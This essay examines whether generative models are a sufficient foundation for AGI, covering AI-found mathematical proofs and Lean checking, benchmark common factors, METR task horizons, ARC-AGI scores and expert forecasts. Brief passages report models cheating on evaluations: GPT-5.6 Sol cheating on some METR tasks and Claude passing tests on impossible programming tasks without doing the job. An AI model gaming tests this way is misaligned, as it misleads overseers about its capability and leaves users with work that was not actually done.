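Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October 6 results had complete Lean proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". People also make mistakes when they write proofs in prose. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while translating one enormous theorem into Lean.

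But a valid proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. A person or another model outside the checker still had to decide what a proof should establish.

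### A missing part or a tool?

Supporters of Marcus can say that Lean is the missing symbolic part. It has explicit variables and rules, never misapplies them, and gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how familiar a problem is. The case is strong for AlphaProof, which could neither search nor learn without Lean to define the legal moves and supply the reward.

The case is weaker for the general models, which found their proofs before formalising them and wrote the Lean code themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to formalise a proof from the 1990s, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. This shows that the model had learned to use a difficult symbolic system. But Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from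 the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

The open project unsorry shows that combining a generative model with a proof checker needs little machinery. General agents such as Claude pick an unproved statement and attempt a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. Each accepted result joins a shared library that makes later proofs easier. AlphaProof has Lean built into its training and search, while the agents in unsorry call it as an external tool.

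The best remaining argument for the symbolic reading is that the laboratories may have used proof checkers to supply rewards for RL before giving any of these models an open problem. A model could then have learned to reason carefully through this training and found its proof without a checker. In that case, proof checkers would have been important for producing the ability, but the finished model would not need a symbolic component to use it.

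On the present evidence, the tool reading better fits how the 2026 proofs were discovered, while the symbolic reading explains much of the confidence in them. Neither reading requires a new foundation. Lean dates from 2013, and it can check a proof of local smoothing only after a person or model has written one. A model can produce the proof without Lean, but readers then have less reason to trust the result.

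### Running code in everyday agents

Most agents use a simpler symbolic system, the interpreter that runs their code. An agent asked to total 3,000 receipts can add them up in its own text and risk a mistake, or write a short program that adds them exactly. It can likewise solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program instead of working out each move in text. In July 2025, Marcus argued that companies were quietly confirming his position by giving their models code interpreters.

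He is right that the combined system is more reliable because it uses exact computation. But nobody had to design a special interface between the network and the symbols. Models write programs because their training data contain so many, and post-training teaches them when to run one. Using a program doesn't show that a model can't reason, any more than using a spreadsheet shows that an accountant can't.

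Running code usually proves less than checking a proof in Lean. A sorting program that passes a hundred tests may fail on the next list, while a formal proof covers every list. Some work can be checked well without a proof. When an agent makes software faster, for example, the computer can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 biology models about fourfold in under four weeks. Other work has no such check. A program that counts refunds as revenue can run without errors, and the earlier experiments in which Claude cheated on impossible programming tasks show that an agent can pass its tests without doing the job.

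### Can predictors only recombine what they have read?

The claim is now false if it means that a model can't solve a problem whose solution is missing from its training data. The 2026 models solved hundreds of problems that nobody had solved before, which the earlier argument about coverage did not guarantee.

Some evidence supports a narrower version, that models only combine techniques people already had. The Decoder explains that, for the Erdős problem, the model applied tools from algebraic number theory to geometry. One of the August results improved on a theorem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where his stopped and gets past its limits with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other fields. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's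 biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that she and her colleagues had recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the AI had not credited.

Missing credit makes the models look more original than they are, but the combinations still weren't easy. Yuen had kept his problem in mind for years, and a month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. Other experts see more than recombination. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in the October papers. Tom Gur of Cambridge, whom 张 quotes on VP ≠ VNP, said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

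Mathematicians also work largely by combining known methods, and there is no agreed test for when a combination becomes a new idea. The narrower claim is therefore hard to refute, but it also gives little indication of what models can't do. The pace of change is another reason not to treat the claim as a limit. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, but it raised the share of the relevant numbers known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. By late November, Faisal notes, mathematicians had certified Claude's proof of the hypothesis.

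However, these models are more than pure predictors because they had post-training, presumably with a great deal of RL. No laboratory has shown that a base model could find such proofs. The results refute a claimed limit on what developers can build from a predictor, which is what matters for whether generative models are the foundation. They don't show how much prediction could do alone.

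## What capability evaluations show about shared and separate progress

If emotional skill, agency and general problem-solving share one foundation, models that are better at one should usually be better at the others, and all the scores should rise when developers improve the shared training. If each needs its own breakthrough, some scores should stall while others rise. Scores on most benchmarks have risen together, but laboratories work on all these abilities at once, which would produce much the same pattern even if each needed a separate breakthrough. Exceptions to the pattern, and cases where only one part of the training changed, are therefore more informative.

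### Extracting a common factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a general ability, g, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same idea to AI, with models as the pupils and benchmarks as the tests. Scores on 14 benchmarks from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 showed a strong "positive manifold", meaning that the benchmarks correlated positively with each other.

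The usual way to extract a common factor is principal component analysis. It searches for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model:

w₁ = the weights w, with ‖w‖ = 1, that maximise Var(w · x)

Here x is a model's list of scores. A second component then captures as much as possible of the variation that is left, and so on. Four invented models show what the components look like:

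| Model | Maths | Coding | Agent tasks | Average | Maths minus agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | +20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | −20 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | +20 |

The first component weights the three benchmarks equally, so it ranks the models by their average score. It accounts for 88% of the variance. The second component is the difference between maths and agent-task scores, and it accounts for the other 12%. Someone who knew only the averages could predict every score to within 10 points, but wouldn't know that B and C are better at agent tasks than at maths.

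In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explained about half the variance in benchmark scores. It had fairly similar positive weights on maths, coding, science questions and games. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on agent benchmarks and negative weights on video understanding and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

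Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases. This may have made the data look more uniform than they are. None of the heavily weighted benchmarks mainly tests emotional skill, so the common factor covers problem-solving and some agency. The conversation benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether emotional skill increases with general ability.

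### Why correlation can't settle the question

Suppose a laboratory improves two unrelated abilities through separate work. Over five yearly releases, each score rises by 10 points a year, with independent random variation of about 5 points. The correlation between the two scores will be about 0.89 because newer models are better at both, even though neither ability affects the other.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One would expect such a small drop if a single ability lay behind all the benchmarks. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, and some of its benchmarks include models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

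Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. AlphaGo seemed to fit the contingent world, because its skill at Go was no use for anything else. Early language models seemed to fit the deep world, because after training on web text they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

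The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. A similar split was still visible in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for maths and 164 for software, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 on software. These gaps are small compared to the rise of about 40 points in the overall index since GPT-4.

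Experiments that train one ability and then measure the others are better evidence than correlations, and their results differ between emotional and reasoning training. Training Qwen3 models on emotional conversations greatly improved that skill but left coding and science scores almost unchanged, as the contingent view predicts.

### What moved the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark, which in its simplest form is:

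expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, nearly 12 points above Claude Fable 5's score in June. Epoch AI had measured a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain from June to November came at about twice the earlier pace. But scores shift as Epoch AI updates the index. Astra went from 166 at release to 169 two months later, so a few points of the increase may not be real.

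Epoch AI's table of scores also contains two natural experiments on post-training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model. The version trained to reason scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0. Models that don't reason before answering have improved by only about 6 points a year, so in both cases the change in post-training raised the score by roughly as much as those models gain in a year.

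OpenAI's models fit the same pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses in the figures OpenAI published in November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted, but their ECI scores are 126 and 153. The common factor therefore measures more than how well the base model predicts text.

So a known kind of training can raise the general factor a long way on an unchanged base model. This supports the view that generative models are a sufficient foundation. It is weaker evidence for the deep world, because much of the index is maths, code and science problems, which are close to what the RL trained on.

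The timing of the wider trend supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths to October 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models and RL. But models also began to use much more computation per answer in those months, and Epoch AI says these changes are hard to separate. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and one of the four measures in that analysis, showed no acceleration, but it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code. If RL mainly helps models when they can try things and correct themselves, this limit would hide much of the benefit.

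### Task lengths

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

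horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to two hours. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples the families of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task. In March 2026 it also corrected its fitting method, which had mistakenly included a penalty on the curve's parameters.

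The bigger problem is that METR has been running out of long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later suite take people 16 hours or more, so an estimate in that range depends on very few tasks.

The same page describes what happened when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated on some tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

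- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. An agent that cheats may be unable to do the task, or may be able to do it but take the shortcut anyway, and a success rate doesn't show which. Small gains in the reliability of each step could explain the growth in horizons up to that point.

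### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish real tasks assigned by the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

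The two groups of tasks gained almost the same number of points, which looks like general progress. Success rates differed much more between kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

That gap could reflect two separate abilities, or a single ability if one kind of work is harder. On the ECI's curve, the same model scores high on an easy benchmark and low on a hard one. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether both rates rise as models improve, but the published estimates by type cover only one period. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the overall rise may not reflect capability alone.

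### ARC-AGI from grids to games

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test how well a solver handles unfamiliar tasks, and people find them easy. In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% and, four years later, GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Years of building larger models had barely raised the score, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised it within months. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so targeted data may have helped.

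ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and leading models initially scored in the low single digits. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the goal is, and plan. People could solve every game, but R&D World reports that all the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Two newer models did no better, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the organisation that runs the tests:

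| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

For about four months, the best ECI scores kept rising while the game scores stayed close to zero, which looked like a clear case of a separate problem. By September the gap had closed for the strongest model. A common factor can explain even that, because some benchmarks have very steep curves. If a is 1, scores rise from 5% for a model three points below the benchmark's difficulty to 95% for a model three points above it.

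The table also contains evidence against a single factor. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, are about equally good at the grid puzzles, but Sonnet 5.5 scores 72% on the games and Inkling 2 Small scores under 3%. GPT-5.6 beats Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles but is far behind it on the games. Learning a rule from examples and discovering one by acting therefore seem to be partly separate skills, at least given how developers currently train models.

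Part of the difference may come from the scaffold, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a standard scaffold that preserved only the notes the model wrote. The best score rose to 99.9% with a second scaffold that kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, the same change raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Much of the apparently poor reasoning was therefore due to lost memory, which better engineering around the model fixed.

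The scaffold can't account for the whole gain, because Astra's 62.7% is still eight times GPT-5.6's score. The model itself must have improved a great deal, but outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from pretraining, from RL in general or from practice on similar games.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who had played the games. With the second scaffold and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The result counts against Sutskever's view that models learn far less than people from each experience, but only for small games with fixed rules. Astra could also draw on all its earlier training. In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for the rules of each game and used it to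 plan. LeCun and Chollet had each thought that something close to this would need a different design.

### The uneven profile

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues proposed a test of general intelligence that focuses on how uneven a system's abilities are. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides human cognition into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and GPT-4 scored 27% while GPT-5 scored 57%.

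The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10, and the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. This is what one would expect if memory is a separate problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a very long context can hide this weakness without fixing it.

Since GPT-5 was released more than a year ago, these gaps have narrowed by different amounts. The later ARC-AGI scores suggest that models have largely closed the gap in reasoning about new problems, mostly through new training. Memory has improved through notes and better scaffolds, as the ARC-AGI-3 result shows, but neither these nor larger models have provided the kind of memory Hendrycks and colleagues tested. The experiments that update a model's parameters after training come closer, but they remain small.

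Agents also do poorly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, partly because of a stronger scaffold, though the same model scored 98.5% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles.

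Epoch AI's staff tested agents on tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next month, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues say benchmarks overstate how well models would do in a real job, partly because test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. In a real job, an agent also has to find out what the task involves.

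Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, thinks this unevenness follows from how laboratories build models. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that training on the public web gave models breadth, but that this source is nearly used up. To make a model good at a niche in finance, researchers now have to find or generate data about it, then clean the data. To teach a model a practical skill, they build RL environments. Like Sutskever, Ng stresses that people generalise better from less text and practice.

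Ng's account is a version of the contingent world, and the heavy spending on RL environments supports it. Ng still expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid improvement, and Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to covering ever more tasks in training, which Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, calls "putting an insane number of things in distribution". But developers would have to pay for every gain separately. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence on the other side, because its designers built the games to be unfamiliar. It would be much stronger if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published what their models had practised on.

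### Is general intelligence already here?

Early in 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. *Are Current Large Language Models Already AGI?* summarises their case. The academics distinguish three levels: passing a Turing test, performing like an expert, and exceeding people. They think leading models had reached the first two. In a 2025 Turing test, people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a human picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

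The main argument is that critics hold AI to a standard that no person meets. Nobody has mastered every subject, and people who misremember things still count as intelligent, so occasional invented facts shouldn't disqualify a model. It also holds that lacking a body or independent goals shouldn't disqualify one. A 2025 survey disagrees on some of these points, and lists embodiment, memory and an understanding of causes among the things models still lack.

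The argument about perfection is sound, but it is weaker when a system lacks an ability that almost everyone has. An expert who couldn't remember on Friday what a colleague had explained on Monday would have a serious impairment, however broad their knowledge. For this reason, ARC Prize uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world often has neither. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, takes a position in between. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

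The *Nature* essay described models as generally intelligent shortly before they scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public could work out without instructions. This result can be seen as one more gap in the models' uneven abilities if general intelligence means expert performance across many fields. But if it means coping with unfamiliar problems, the essay was wrong when it appeared, though its claim was much easier to defend by September.

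## What researchers expect and how the question changes a forecast

In early 2025, about three quarters of the AI researchers who answered a survey question doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Leaders of the largest AI companies expect AGI within a few years or say it may already be here. Part of this disagreement is about whether current methods lack something AGI needs. The rest comes from different definitions of AGI, ideas of what counts as a current method, and guesses about how fast new methods will appear.

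### The 2025 AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025, together with a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people. About two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475.

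The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. By March 2025 it could have meant larger pretraining runs, pretraining followed by large amounts of RL, or complete agents with code interpreters, search and notes. Someone who expects a pretrained model with RL and good notes to reach AGI should answer "unlikely" on the first reading and "likely" on the last. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the 24 panel members took recent reasoning models into account, not just larger pretraining runs, and still found that AI systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of events.

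The statement gave no date either, so a respondent who expected one new method to produce AGI by 2028 could choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2090.

### Surveys that ask for a date

The most detailed survey of 2026 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It started in June 2025, and respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

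Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system on sale to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked for the chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

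The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Headlines tend to report the 2050 date without this condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives a rough unconditional chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

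Other surveys used other definitions, and the dates vary enormously:

| Respondents | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
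| Participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first row comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a later posting of their results. The median answer was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI and 2050 among researchers on a list of the 100 most cited. People who choose to work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic.

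The two rows from 2023 are the hardest to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects like this one among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also notes that the median for the first question was 2060 only a year earlier.

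The effect can be much larger for very small probabilities. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), cites the institute's finding that people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and were shown examples of other rare events, their estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Forecast dates for AGI are probably less sensitive to wording, but a ten-year difference between two surveys is still hard to interpret if their wording also differed.

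### Davos in January 2026, and since

The public disagreement was unusually clear at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports four positions:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He put it five to ten years away and thought it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.
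- LeCun said language models would never reach humanlike intelligence.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not there, but he had said that AI was already beginning to pass human-level AGI.

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. According to 澎湃新闻, he called AGI very likely within five years in April, then gave a range of three to five years in June and two to three in October. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, but his estimates have clearly become shorter. His definition of AGI remains strict. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity by itself. In January he said that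 coming up with an important conjecture is much harder than proving one, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 would not satisfy him on their own.

LeCun hasn't changed his position. In late November, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. This claim applies only to text-only training, and leading models also train on images and on the results of their own actions. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls Amodei "deluded".

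In September, by contrast, OpenAI's Brockman suggested that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. Siegler quotes him as saying that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it did under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and is now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

All of these forecasters have commercial interests. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors at one site in Texas, according to Fried, and Fortune (2025) observes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending on this scale. LeCun was raising about a billion dollars for an alternative when he warned of a "big bubble explosion" at the AI laboratories (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May, as well as a laboratory that sells Gemini.

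The sceptical academics aren't neutral either. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, works at IBM. Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, describes an IBM project that combines neural networks with the kind of explicit rules Rossi thinks they need. University researchers can rarely afford to train leading models, so they would have a smaller role if progress depended on scale. These interests don't show who is wrong, but a statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Hassabis said in January that models like his own were not enough.

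### A worked timeline

The question of whether AGI needs a breakthrough can enter a forecast as a single probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it needs none and a 60% chance that it needs two. Each of the two arrives independently at a rate of 0.25 a year, which means an average wait of four years. There is also a 90% chance that everything else is in place, including chips, electricity, money and legal permission. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts fit together. The chance of AGI within t years is:

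P = r · [ q + (1 − q) · (1 − e^(−λt))² ]

Here q is the chance that AGI needs no breakthrough, λ is the rate at which each breakthrough arrives, and r is the chance that everything else is in place. Over five years, each breakthrough has a 71.3% chance of arriving, so the chance of getting both is 50.9%:

0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.509) = 0.635

If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the chance of getting both rises to 84.3% and the total rises from 63.5% to 81.5%. The table adds an optimist, who is 80% sure that AGI needs no breakthrough, and a sceptic, who gives that only 10%. The last two columns assume that breakthroughs are much rarer:

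| Chance that AGI needs no breakthrough | 0.25 a year | Doubled to 0.5 | 0.05 a year | Doubled to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.2% | 87.2% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| 40% | 63.5% | 81.5% | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| 10% | 50.2% | 77.2% | 13.0% | 21.5% |

At a rate of 0.25, the optimist's and the sceptic's forecasts differ by 31 percentage points. Doubling the rate cuts the gap to 10 points, mostly because the sceptic's forecast rises. If AI can find missing pieces quickly, whether any are missing has much less effect on the forecast. A person can therefore agree with LeCun that language models lack something essential and still expect AGI within a few years.

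Doubling has much less effect if each breakthrough takes 20 years on average, shrinking the gap only from 60 points to 53. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI needs a breakthrough may instead disagree about how long one takes.

The model's result also depends on how the two breakthroughs are related. It would fall from 63.5% to 55.2% if work on the second could start only after the first had arrived, and rise to 74.5% if one insight supplied both. Many surveys also leave out part of r. For example, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the respondents' dates should be earlier than those in an unconditional forecast.

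### Does AI speed up AI research?

The assumption that AI doubles the rate of discovery is hard to check, and the two laboratories that have published evidence seem to disagree. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fried reports that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI.

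In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to the technology news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in recent gains.

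The reports are easier to reconcile than they look, because OpenAI measured success on tasks and Google DeepMind measured the pace of progress. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

With f at 0.46, research would go 1.85 times as fast, not quite the doubling in the model. But if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI would do only 0.23 of the total and research would go 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, not a share of research time, so the true effect could be smaller still, especially if people have to check the work. A steady index doesn't rule out a speed-up, because each further gain may have become harder, in which case a laboratory would need AI's help just to keep its old pace.

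A forecast depends as much on the kind of work as on the amount. Before running the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors predicted whether an agent could produce a paper that the original researchers would review favourably. Seven gave it a chance of 30% or less, and one gave it 95%. When asked what would cause a failure, seven chose a lack of creativity and judgment, and one chose execution.

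If they are right, AI will speed up the engineering in AI research more than the discovery of new methods. The model also assumes that the rate of discovery doesn't depend on which capabilities AI still lacks, but it may. An AI that can't learn from months of experience may be a poor researcher. In that case, people would have to solve continual learning largely by themselves before AI could help much with the rest.

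### How past predictions turned out

Sceptics have often been wrong about specific abilities. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object, though a right answer in words doesn't show that a model could control a robot. Later in 2022, Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. Marcus wrote of arbitrary proofs, so one success doesn't strictly refute him, but this proof is a very demanding example. His prediction that AI would not be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks more likely to hold.

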